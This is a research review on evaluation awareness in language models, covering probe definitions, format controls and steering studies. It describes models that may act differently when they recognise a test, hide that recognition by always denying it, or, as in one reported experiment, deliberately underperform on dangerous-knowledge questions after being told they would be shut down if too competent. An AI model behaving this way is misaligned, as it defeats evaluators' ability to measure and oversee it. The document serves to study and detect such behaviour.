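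*I*(*T*; *S*) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ *I*(*T*; *S*).

Each inequality holds because processing can lose information but can't create it. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about *T* as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal only facts about language, not about BERT.

For a chat model, an unrestricted decoder could recover whether the student's message has an even number of letters, and whether it matches an item in MMLU. It could not recover who sent the message, because the activations depend only on the text. So even under this very permissive definition, the awareness set does not include the true answer to "Am I being tested?" It does include every feature of the text that bears on the answer, whether or not the model uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how this could mislead in the case of Othello. A powerful probe might recover only the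 list of moves from the activations, then work out the board using rules it learned during its own training. Likewise, a probe for tests might recover the student's text and compare it with benchmark items it has memorised.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on such probes. They give every distinct word a random label, train a probe of the same design to predict these labels, and compute

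selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They argue that only the probe itself can learn the random labels, so a probe with high accuracy on the control task would succeed regardless of what the network had computed. When identifying parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe relied on spurious features.

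Both the method and its premise have critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that other evidence suggested was the most selective of those compared, yet it reached 74.48 percent on the random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot encode a random task, because the labels are attached to words and activations that identify the word already contain what a probe needs. Pimentel and colleagues object that the best possible solution to a control task is a look-up table, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no difference between a probe that learns a task and activations that encode it, and think researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train.

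A control can also target one particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state will succeed when patched into a model. A state's position in the chain of reasoning already helps predict this, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, which shows that they used information beyond position. An analogous control for tests would shuffle labels among prompts of the same format.

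This leaves open which decoders the definition should permit. Pimentel and colleagues concede that many researchers care about how easily information can be extracted, but they leave it to others to define ease. Their own experiments show that ease matters in practice. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as a simple list of word vectors, but the trained probes extracted more from BERT than from the list in only five of eleven languages. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a measure that could be used here. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which penalises a probe for its complexity as well as its errors. Whoever used this measure in the definition would still have to choose a cut-off.

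### Causal use

The causal-use definition requires that the network itself do something with the information:

*p* ∈ A(*x*) ⇔ a component *c* of *h*(*x*) encodes *p*, and changing *c* alone changes *F*(*h*(*x*)) in the way the meaning of *p* predicts.

The case for a causal requirement goes back to Jerry Fodor, who held that a genuine representation must have causal powers. Goldstein and Levinstein use this condition to rule out the clever Othello probe. If Othello-GPT tracks the board, then editing the coordinate for a square from black to white should change which moves the model predicts. If the model never used the coordinate, the edit should change nothing. In the experiments they review, the predictions did change as expected. The change must also fit the meaning of the edit, which they illustrate with grammar. Editing the activations for "these" in "I ate these" from plural to singular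 should make "apple" more likely as the next word and "apples" less likely. A change from "apples" to gibberish would show only that the edit had damaged something.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the same point with a paper map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the printing factory. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map exploits neither kind of information. Someone who navigates with it exploits the information about streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. If carrying information were enough for representation, nearly everything would represent nearly everything, since most things correlate at least slightly with most others.

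Harding tests the requirement with an intervention that should reduce the information about a property and leave the activation vector otherwise unchanged. If the network then does worse on a task, it was using that information for the task. Nobody knows exactly how the downstream part of the network decodes the information, so Harding requires the intervention to reduce it relative to every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for that part. She suggests that such a probe should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same kind should do as well. She also requires that the activations be able to misrepresent the property. This suits the student's case, because a network that treats the student's message as a test has made an error, and the definition should be able to describe it as one.

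Harding's test needs adjusting for evaluation awareness because it looks for a drop in performance. If a model deliberately answers badly when it recognises a test, removing the recognition would raise its score. Yetman's account avoids this problem by requiring robust behaviour related to the property, whether or not that behaviour is successful. He argues that the same representation can support reliable success or reliable failure, depending on the procedure that uses it, just as a map can reliably mislead someone who holds it upside down.

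Harding's definition also depends on the task. A model might use its recognition of a test when deciding whether to refuse a harmful request, but not when answering a question about mitochondria. If only the mitochondria question counts, *p* is not in the awareness set, because the right answer is the same in a test as in real use. Yetman prefers to consider behaviour across all tasks to which the property is relevant, in which case *p* might be in the set. This is more useful to an evaluator who wants to know how the model would act elsewhere, but it makes A(*x*) depend partly on what the network would do with inputs other than *x*.

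### Idle, redundant and missing states

Small invented networks show what causal use adds to decodability and where it fails. In the first, one coordinate *f* is 1 for neatly formatted prompts and 0 for others. An evaluator collects 500 tests and 500 messages from real users. The neatly formatted prompts are 475 of the tests and 25 of the real messages, including the student's. The network gives *f* a weight of zero and computes its answer from the other coordinates. A probe that reads *f* labels 95 percent of the prompts correctly and has an AUROC of 0.95, so *p* is decodable. Setting *f* to 0 for the student's question does not change the answer, so *p* is not in the set under the causal-use definition.

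Even if *f* did influence the output, this would not be enough. A network might use *f* to decide whether to answer in a neat list. We would expect that behaviour if *f* meant "this text is neatly formatted", but not if it meant "I am being tested".

In a second network, two coordinates, *c*₁ and *c*₂, both equal 1 if the network has registered a test. The network refuses a harmful request if at least one of them is 1:

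refuse ⇔ max(*c*₁, *c*₂) = 1.

Setting only one of *c*₁ and *c*₂ to 0 changes nothing, because the other is still 1, but setting both to 0 turns the refusal into compliance. An experimenter who tests one coordinate at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the information. Harding's requirement handles this case, because an intervention on *c*₁ alone doesn't qualify if a probe on *c*₂ still succeeds. But it protects only against copies within the vector *h*(*x*). If the second copy is at another token position, or a later layer recomputes the information, the experimenter can still make the same mistake. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 possible copies have more than a million combinations.

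In a third network, a coordinate *z* is +1 if the network has concluded that this is a test, −1 if it has concluded that it is not, and 0 if the question never arose. The network answers guardedly if *z* is +1 and normally otherwise.

| State | *z* | Output | Output after switching *z* to the other verdict (or from 0 to +1) | Output after setting *z* to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that this is a test | +1 | Guarded | Ordinary | Ordinary |
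| Concludes that this is not a test | −1 | Ordinary | Guarded | Ordinary |
| Never considers it | 0 | Ordinary | Guarded | Ordinary |

Switching the verdict changes the output in every row. If this is the criterion, the network counts as aware of *p* even when it never considered *p*, because the experimenter has introduced the proposition, much as a question would. If the criterion is instead that removing the content of *z* changes the output, only the network that believes it is being tested counts as aware, and symmetry fails again. Neither intervention separates a network that has ruled out a test from one that never thought of it, because they behave alike. The difference can matter to an evaluator, since a small change to the prompt might reverse a conclusion the network has already reached. A defender of causal use may nevertheless accept that the interventions miss this difference,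 on the grounds that a difference with no effect is of no interest.

### Causal claims with unrestricted maps

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the dispute over which decoders to permit recurs with interventions, which some researchers had hoped would end it. Its subject is *causal abstraction*, a method for showing that a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers look for an alignment map, a reversible transformation of the activations after which certain coordinates play the role of a variable in the algorithm. To test a map, they run the network on one input, replace those coordinates with their values from another input, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement. The proportion of successes is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

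Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map may be any reversible function, a perfect map always exists between any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no layer gives two inputs the same activations;
- at every layer, some activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has suitably ordered neurons for the algorithm's variables;
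- the network solves the task correctly, as the algorithm does.

Two algorithms can produce identical replies in different ways. One first determines whether the message is a test and then chooses how to answer. The other computes the reply directly from the message's wording and format, with no variable for whether it is a test. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a perfect map exists for both algorithms, so the existence of a map cannot show whether the network ever registered that it was being tested.

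The experiments go further than the theorem, because they include networks that cannot do the task. One task is to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached an interchange accuracy of 100 percent on language models with random weights. In a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, non-linear maps exceeded 80 percent on untrained networks. Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy in the name task only once the model had finished training.

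Sutter and colleagues note that the theorem proves a map exists, but doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Requiring a map to generalise is therefore a real constraint, although the maps in their experiments succeeded on held-out examples of the same kind. They also found that simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so the complexity of the map a researcher needs is evidence that accuracy alone doesn't provide. But they see no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy, and some information in networks appears to be non-linear. A causal-use definition needs a restriction on *G* just as much as decodability does, and at present linearity is mostly a working assumption.

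### Availability

A person's pupils widen in dim light. Information about the brightness of the room controls this response, yet the person may not have given the light a thought. If awareness requires more than such a reflex, causal use is too weak, and the availability definition adds to it:

*p* ∈ A(*x*) ⇔ a component *c* of *h*(*x*) encodes *p*, and the network's reports and at least *m* other kinds of later computation can draw on *c*.

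This definition is close to what Ned Block calls access consciousness. It also resembles global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In that theory, a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. The definition only describes what the encoding would have to do, and whether language models have anything like a workspace is an empirical question. The definition is likely to satisfy symmetry, because a network that can use *c* to report a test should also be able to use *c* to report that there is no test, or that it is unsure.

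In a transformer, every later layer reads from the residual stream, so in one sense all of them "can draw on" anything written there, including the idle coordinate *f* of the first toy network. The definition therefore separates awareness from decodability only if it requires later computations to respond to *c* in some circumstances. The experimenter must then choose those circumstances and the number *m*, which has no obviously right value.

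The main objection is that the definition may exclude what evaluators most need to find. Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests but could use that information only to control the engine. It could not report the detection, so "this is a test" would not be in its awareness set, even though the detection made the tests invalid. A language model could likewise have a signal that makes it write safer code in tests and has no other effect. Under the availability definition, a test can therefore be invalid even if the model is unaware that it is being tested.

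Report is the easiest part to check, but a model can also form its report from scratch after the question. In current chat models, each token position draws only on itself and on earlier positions, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, so asking "Was that a test?" after the student's message leaves the activations over the message unchanged. An experimenter can then alter the encoding of *p* at those positions and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model drew on something that was present before the question. If it doesn't, the model may have worked out its answer from the text, or it may have used a redundant copy of the encoding.

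### Question-answering

The question-answering definition dispenses with activations and uses only the model's replies. It first needs a number for how strongly the model affirms *p*. Hofweber and colleagues supply one in their account of credence, or strength of belief. They ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways in which it might assent, such as "yes" or "indeed". Call this sum *as*(*p*), and the corresponding sum for dissent *ds*(*p*). The credence is

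*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)).

They divide by the sum because a model may also avoid the question, for instance by saying that an AI system can't address such matters. Suppose that after the student's message the model would assent with probability 0.18, dissent with probability 0.42 and avoid the question with probability 0.40. Its credence that this is a test is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.42), or 0.3. Replies such as "I am quite sure that *p*" don't count towards either sum. Hofweber and colleagues want to keep a model's credence separate from its comments on its own certainty, so that researchers can check whether the two agree.

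With this number in hand, the definition for a set *X* of labelled inputs reads

*p* ∈ A ⇔ the AUROC of *cr*(*p*) over *X* is above 0.5.

Li and colleagues' transcript-sorting scores measure something very similar. The measure requires no access to a model's activations and no choice of decoder, since the model does its own decoding. It is also useful in practice, because a model that cannot distinguish tests from real use even when asked is unlikely to adapt its behaviour to the difference, though it could still respond to a cue it cannot report.

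Like decodability, this definition assigns *p* to a whole set of inputs, so it doesn't describe what the model took into account while it answered the student. Applying a threshold to the credence on one input would turn the definition into a measure of belief and break symmetry in the same way as before. The credence itself also can't reveal unawareness, because the method gives a number to any proposition somebody asks about, even one that had never occurred to the model. Hofweber and colleagues regard it as an advantage that their method applies to every proposition.

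The main objection to this definition is therefore that asking the question may itself make the model aware, as one would expect from the logic of awareness. An experimenter could alter the earlier activations, as described for reports, to test whether an answer depended on a state that preceded the question, but would then be using the availability definition rather than the question-answering one. Deception is another problem. Hofweber and colleagues state that the credences they measure capture only revealed belief and that their method fails for models that have learned to lie. A model that wanted to hide its recognition of tests could answer "no" every time. If its credence never varied, its AUROC would be 0.5 and the definition would classify it as unaware.

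### The definitions compared

The following table includes two versions of the student's question. In the first, the question has the neat formatting typical of tests, but the model never considered whether it was being tested. In the second, the model mistook the question for a test, but its answer about mitochondria would have been the same if it hadn't. None of the definitions guarantees the remaining restriction from epistemic logic, that agents know what they are aware of. This restriction concerns the states an agent considers possible, which a definition of A alone does not specify.

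| Definition | Symmetry | Generated by primitive propositions | Student's question, never considered | Student's question, taken for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Holds for a set of inputs; fails for a threshold on one score | Fails for linear probes because of XOR; unrestricted decoders admit almost everything the text settles | *p* is in if the probe reads formatting | *p* is in if the probe's score follows the model's verdict |
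| Causal use | Fails if the criterion is removal and a verdict of "no test" has no effect | Not guaranteed, since the output may depend on a combination and not on its parts | Out if the criterion is removal; may be in if it is switching the verdict | Out for the biology answer alone; in if the verdict affects other tasks |
| Availability | Holds if the model can report either verdict | Not guaranteed | Out, unless the experimenter mistakes a fresh answer for a stored one | In if reports and enough other computations can draw on the verdict |
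| Question-answering | Holds for a set of inputs; fails for a threshold on one credence | Fails if the model can judge the parts but not a long formula | In if the model sorts such inputs better than chance when asked | In under the same condition, unless the model hides its verdict |

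## Probe studies of evaluation awareness and their format controls

Researchers who look for evaluation awareness inside a network usually start with a linear probe, which measures it under the decodability definition. They must choose which prompts to label as tests and which as real use, and much of the disagreement in this literature is about that choice. Tests and ordinary messages differ in layout, length and vocabulary as well as in purpose, so a probe can separate them without detecting purpose.

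### The standard procedure

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, set out a procedure that later studies have copied, adapted and criticised:

1. Write contrasting prompts. The main set contains 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with a "yes" and a "no" option. Every question gives two texts, which are identical except that one continues with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no". The options A and B are balanced, so that the letters themselves cancel out.
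2. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at the answer letter in every layer.
3. In each layer ℓ, subtract the "no" activation from the "yes" activation, average the differences over all the questions, and rescale the result to length one. This gives a direction *v*<sub>ℓ</sub>.
4. Score a new prompt *x* by projecting the activation at each of its *T* tokens onto that direction and taking the average: *s*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x*) = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>ℓ,i</sub>(*x*) · *v*<sub>ℓ</sub>.
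5. Choose the layer whose scores best separate a labelled set of tests from real messages, as measured by AUROC.
6. Choose a threshold above which a prompt counts as a test. Nguyen and colleagues pick the one with the highest value of *J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1, where sensitivity is the share of tests above the threshold and specificity the share of real messages below it. A threshold that catches 80 percent of tests and clears 70 percent of real messages has *J* = 0.5, and guessing has *J* = 0.

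Probe studies often vary slightly in where they read activations and how they label examples. Heidari and colleagues read activations only at the last token of a new prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) reused the 2025 questions but recorded the activation at the bracket after the answer letter, because fixed positions often landed on padding. Donnelly and colleagues also trained probes on labels taken from a model's own words. They contrasted the first sentence that mentions a test in one reasoning trace with a sentence of similar length and format from a trace that never mentions one.

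Both texts in each of the 2025 pairs raise the question of testing, so the resulting direction reflects a difference in verdict rather than a difference in awareness. The same is true of the pairs that Heidari and colleagues use.

### Results for Llama-3.3-70B

Nguyen and colleagues applied the procedure to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. They used six training sets, which gave them 480 directions, one for each layer and training set. They chose the layers and the threshold using 400 labelled prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD).

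The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.829 on the SAD prompts, but its training data came from the same collection. The probe built from direct questions about testing reached 0.816, and the weakest of the six probes reached 0.642. A random direction in the same layer scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The direct-question probe also transferred best to other material, including mathematics and science benchmark items contrasted with real user messages. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that it detected meaningful features of evaluation and did not just exploit spurious correlations.

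They also trained a probe on factual statements, such as a claim about cells, paired with right and wrong verdicts on whether the statements were true. None of this training data concerned tests, yet the probe scored 0.795 on the SAD prompts, compared with 0.816 for the probe trained on questions about testing. If a direction for "this verdict is correct" sorts the prompts almost as well, the higher score is weak evidence that the other direction represents "I am being tested".

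The random baseline was also easy to beat. Each real probe came from the best of 80 layers, chosen on the same prompts used to score it, whereas the random direction was tested at only one layer.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the direct-question probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception:

| Test set | Content | Prompts | Classified as tests |
|---|---|---|---|
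| AI Liar | Short role-plays in which lying pays, such as a medical AI rewarded for recommending the worse treatment | 270 | 37.04% |
| Insider Trading | Transcripts of an automated trader that has used inside information and must report to its manager | 1,494 | 100% |
| Roleplaying | Scenarios with a strategic reason to lie, such as a student who wants a deadline extended | 371 | 80.59% |
| Sandbagging | Multiple-choice questions with an instruction to hide certain abilities | 1,000 | 94.2% |

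They inferred that models may easily recognise current deception tests as artificial, so these tests may be less informative than their designers hope. They suggested that AI Liar had the lowest figure because its prompts are concise and resemble real situations.

The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the probe responds to the format of the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues found that prompts on the "test" side tended to contain more structured or formatted elements, while those on the other side were slightly shorter. Some real requests were classified as tests because they resembled benchmark mathematics, such as a request to find the non-repeating elements in a list of numbers. The Sandbagging prompts have the layout of a benchmark, and the Insider Trading transcripts are all versions of one scenario, so 1,494 identical classifications are much less informative than they would be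 for unrelated tests. Within these two sets, transcripts in which the model behaved deceptively tended to score as more test-like than honest ones. Both kinds come from the same test, so the score must respond to something besides whether the prompt is a test.

A high AUROC on new prompts, if it beats suitable controls, shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups. The claim about deception tests requires more evidence, because that information may be about layout, subject or correctness, and the model may not use it.

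### How much the wording of prompts explains

The test and real-use prompts in SAD are easy to tell apart without activations. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier using only which words occurred in each prompt, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" and "would" pointed to tests, and "write" and "message" to real use, because the tests in this set are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the rest are requests from users. Noël warns against concluding that word counts beat probes, since the classifier was trained on this set's labels and the probes were not. Still, the result means that any direction correlated with multiple-choice format will score well on these prompts.

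Noël also measured how well a direction with no consistent meaning can do. The starting point was a set of published probes for four Qwen2.5 models, built from 204 questions with the answer letter swapped, much as in the standard procedure. Before averaging, Noël multiplied each pair's difference by +1 or −1 at random:

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *s*<sub>i</sub>(*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>), with each *s*<sub>i</sub> equal to +1 or −1.

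A scrambled direction is tested with the same prompts and the same choice of best layer, but it no longer points from "no" to "yes". The published scores are the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 in the best layer. Scrambled directions reached between 70 and 116 percent of those scores, depending on the model and the prompt layout. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while scrambled directions reached 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other.

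These models have at most 7 billion parameters, so the comparison does not refute the result for Llama-3.3-70B. On the same scale, that model's AUROC of 0.816 becomes 0.316, well above the scrambled scores for Qwen2.5-7B. But the larger model has 80 layers to choose from, so its scrambled directions might also score higher.

The direction depends on how the researcher phrases the contrast. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest real use, combined them into 36 contrasts, and wrapped them around identical tasks. Directions built from the same contrast but different tasks were almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different contrasts had a cosine of only 0.375, or an angle of about 68 degrees. If every contrast isolated a single direction for "I am being tested", changing the wording should not have mattered so much. Noël recommends reporting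 results for many wordings, along with the score of a meaningless direction, and explicitly leaves open whether models represent being evaluated.

### Crossing context with format

A more direct way to separate purpose from layout is to vary them independently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built four sets of prompts for this:

- *Benchmark format, evaluation*: items from MMLU, from ARC (school science) and from GSM8K (school mathematics).
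- *Casual format, deployment*: the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users shared.
- *Benchmark format, deployment*: ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as benchmark items. It first sorted the messages by the kind of reasoning they required and left out those that fitted no benchmark. The instructions told it to preserve the user's task, to leave the correct option unmarked and not to mention an evaluation.
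- *Casual format, evaluation*: the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about conversations.

The student's pasted biology question belongs with the rewritten ShareGPT messages, since a real user sent it in the format of a benchmark.

A probe could have used length to tell the benchmark items from the ShareGPT messages, because their median lengths were 248 and 113 characters. Devbunova divided the benchmark items into 30 bins by length and sampled the same number of ShareGPT messages for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each set. The matching covers only these two sets, and the rewritten messages are slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter.

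The network was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Instead of averaging differences, Devbunova trained a logistic regression on the activation at the last token, which also yields a linear probe. The *standard* probe learned only from benchmark items and casual user messages, the contrast in which purpose and format always go together. The *paired* probe learned from all four sets, with the label following purpose, and Devbunova kept back a fifth of the data to test it. In layer 24 the probes classified these shares of prompts as evaluation:

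| Probe | Benchmark items (evaluation) | MuTual lines (evaluation) | ShareGPT messages (deployment) | Rewritten ShareGPT messages (deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

With the four sets weighted equally, the standard probe classified a prompt's purpose correctly in 51.1 percent of cases, barely better than guessing. Those same classifications matched the prompt's format in 98.3 percent of cases. The choice of layer made little difference, as the standard probe misclassified between 94.3 and 94.6 percent of the rewritten messages in the five layers with full results.

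Devbunova also ruled out formality as the cue. Nearly all the messages were still classified as deployment after being rewritten in a formal, academic tone without a benchmark layout. Some rewrites had accidentally acquired a filled-in answer field, which hid part of the effect of format. The standard probe classified 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94 to 95 percent afterwards.

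#### Is 94.5 percent an error rate?

Devbunova counts the rewritten messages as false positives because they came from users, and by that standard the probe fails. But the model may well classify a ShareGPT question with four options as a benchmark item, as it may the student's question. If so, the probe's output correctly reflects the model's classification. The 0 percent for MuTual also fits this interpretation, because the opening line of an everyday dialogue contains little to suggest a test.

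*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does judge by format. The study reused Devbunova's prompts in testing 37 models and found that this one, when asked, also classified benchmark-style user messages as tests. So the standard probe might detect format alone, or it might detect a conclusion that the model draws from format, and the 2×2 design cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The design does show that a standard probe's high accuracy gives no reason to believe that it detects anything beyond format, which undermines the usual argument from probe accuracy to evaluation awareness.

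#### What the paired probe learned

Devbunova interprets the paired probe's success as a sign that the probe learned the underlying concept once format no longer predicted the label. If so, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct encodes a prompt's purpose separately from its layout, and better training data is enough for a probe to detect that purpose.

The perfect score on MuTual makes this hard to accept. Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue, without the question that made it a test item, and calls the result an approximation of a conversational evaluation. Nobody could identify such a line as a test by its content, so a probe that labels every one "evaluation" has more likely learned to recognise MuTual. Similarly, the probe could have distinguished the rewritten messages from real benchmark items by traces of DeepSeek-V3's style.

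A little algebra shows how easy this is. Suppose the activations for each of the four sets form a tight cluster, with centres *m*₁ to *m*₄. To assign a label *y*<sub>i</sub>, either +1 or −1, to each cluster, a linear probe needs weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

*w* · *m*<sub>i</sub> + *b* = *y*<sub>i</sub> for *i* = 1, 2, 3, 4.

These are four equations with thousands of unknowns, and they have a solution for any choice of labels unless the four centres lie in one plane. (The four cases in the XOR example did lie in one plane, which is why no linear probe could classify them correctly.) A probe can therefore learn any grouping of four recognisable sources, even a meaningless one. Devbunova could test for this by training a probe to separate benchmark items and casual user messages from the other two sets. If this probe also scored above 90 percent, the paired probe's accuracy would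 be no evidence that it had learned about purpose.

Prompts from sources outside the training data are a better test. Devbunova tried two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and neither probe classified any of their 920 prompts as evaluation. A probe that had learned the general concept of an evaluation should have flagged at least some of them. Perhaps the model did not recognise these requests as tests, since many are single sentences that a malicious user could have written. But then the paired probe would be tracking whether the model treats a prompt as a test, not the prompt's actual purpose, and the 100 percent for MuTual would make no sense. A simpler explanation for both results is that the probes learned to identify the sources of their training data.

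Devbunova concludes only that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors, and does not claim that evaluation awareness is absent from the network. The study covers one fairly small model and only linear probes. The finding about the standard probe will probably carry over to other models, since it depends mainly on how the usual datasets are built. The evidence for the paired probe's success is much weaker.

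### Probe scores across training stages

Heidari and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used directions from their 16 user-and-evaluator pairs to score 100 WildChat messages and 100 items from MASK, an honesty benchmark, resampled ten times. In every model, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5 in all layers.

They argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction, because the members of each pair match in style, length and topic. This controls what goes into the direction, but they acknowledge that the prompts it has to separate still differ in all these respects. Even a slight format component in the direction could therefore help separate them. The results for Nemotron3-49B are a specific reason for caution. When they averaged over all tokens, the middle and late layers had an AUROC of about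 0.3, so the direction separated the prompts the wrong way round. They found that a threshold set on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, pointed in the wrong direction on MASK, so the direction is not a general signal of being tested.

Olmo3's developers have published versions of two sizes of the model from several stages of training, which let Heidari and colleagues track the signal through training. The *base* model has only learned to predict text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it on example responses, *direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains it to favour better answers over worse ones, and a last stage trains it to reason before answering. The base models already separated tests from real messages to some extent. The AUROC rose markedly after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off.

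The directions followed the same pattern. Those from the three later stages were within 4 degrees of each other (cosines of at least 0.998), while the base model's direction differed from them by about 44 degrees in the 7-billion-parameter model (cosine 0.72) and 34 degrees in the 32-billion-parameter model (cosine 0.83). Fine-tuning might have taught the models to represent whether they are talking to a user or an evaluator. But it also taught them to handle conversations, including the markers that surround each message. The probe reads the activation at the last of these markers, so the improvement could partly reflect learning the conversation format. In Noël's smaller models, rewording the contrast turned the direction further than fine-tuning did here, so results from one set of 16 pairs may not hold for another.

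### Probe scores and what models write

Heidari and colleagues also measured verbalized evaluation awareness. Each model produced three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 rated every response from 0 (no sign that the model thinks it is being tested) to 3 (the model adapts its answer to the test). At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses got a 0. In the larger Olmo3, the share of responses rated above 0 rose from 0.9 percent in the base model to 3.4 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1 percent after the reasoning stage. In the smaller Olmo3, it rose from 0.5 to 3.7 percent and then fell slightly.

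Decodability and verbalization both increased with fine-tuning, but they hardly matched on individual prompts. The rank correlation between the probe score and the rating stayed below 0.19 in absolute value in every layer of all six models. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the two measures track different signals.

A correlation of 0.19 sounds negligible, but it could not have been very large here. If a fraction *p* of the responses have a rating above 0, and we ignore the rare differences between positive ratings, the rank correlation is

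ρ = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3*p*(1 − *p*)),

where the AUROC now measures how well the probe score ranks responses that mention a test above the others. For Qwen3-32B, with *p* = 0.053, even a perfect probe would reach only 0.39. The actual peak of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, if we allow the relation to run in either direction. For Nemotron3-49B, where 5 of 3,000 responses had a positive rating, the ceiling is 0.07.

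The comparison with random directions is therefore more informative than the size of the correlation. For Qwen3-32B, the best random direction reached a correlation of 0.134, or an AUROC of about 0.67. The probe beat the random baseline in only two of the six models, both narrowly. This supports Heidari and colleagues' conclusion, though with so few positive ratings they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

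A repeat of the analysis used a judge with a scale from 0 to 100 and looser instructions. This judge gave positive ratings to 57 to 67 percent of the responses from fine-tuned Olmo3 models, against 3 to 6 percent from the first judge. The probe still did no better than a random direction. The looser judge mostly gave positive ratings for reasoning about an assigned role or about instructions. In a sample of 80 responses that it rated highly and the first judge rated 0, only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation. The comparison therefore had many positive cases, but few of them involved evaluation awareness.

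Adding the direction to the activations changed what the models wrote. Steering towards "evaluator" raised the average rating by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo3 and 0.2 in the larger one. The effect in Qwen3-32B was irregular. Steering towards "real user" did not reliably lower the ratings, which were already close to 0. The effect grew across training stages in the smaller Olmo3, but in the larger one it was strongest in the base model.

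Adding the direction can influence whether a model mentions being tested. But the direction was built from sentences about evaluators, so adding it may simply make the model more likely to write about evaluators, just as a direction built from sentences about weddings might make it write about weddings. The result doesn't show that the unsteered model uses this direction to produce its answers.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether steering with their probes changed a model's answers, rather than its remarks. They told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that it was being evaluated on dangerous knowledge, that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, and that it should get as many questions wrong as possible. Its accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity fell from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Steering recovered less than 5 percent of the loss, or about two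 percentage points. Adding a sentence at the end of the prompt saying that the model was in deployment and need not fear being shut down recovered 83 percent of it. They suggest that the model does not use the representation decoded by the probes when it underperforms in this way. The prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, which it could do without judging whether it was being tested.

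## Intervention studies of whether the decoded signal drives behaviour

Nguyen and colleagues decoded a test-related signal from Llama-3.3-70B, but steering with it barely changed how the model answered. To test whether "I am being tested" meets the causal-use definition, researchers have to change the state that seems to encode it and measure the effect on the output. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they change that state.

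### Adding, removing and swapping a signal

Let *h* be an activation and *v* a direction of length one that points from "real use" to "test". The component of *h* along *v* is *c* = *h* · *v*. Three common interventions change *c* and leave the rest of *h* alone:

- *Steering* turns *h* into *h* + α*v*, so *c* becomes *c* + α.
- *Ablation* removes the component, *h* − *cv*, so *c* becomes 0. A milder version sets *c* to its average over ordinary text.
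- *Patching* gives *c* the value it had when the model processed a different input. Researchers can also copy the whole vector *h* from the other run.

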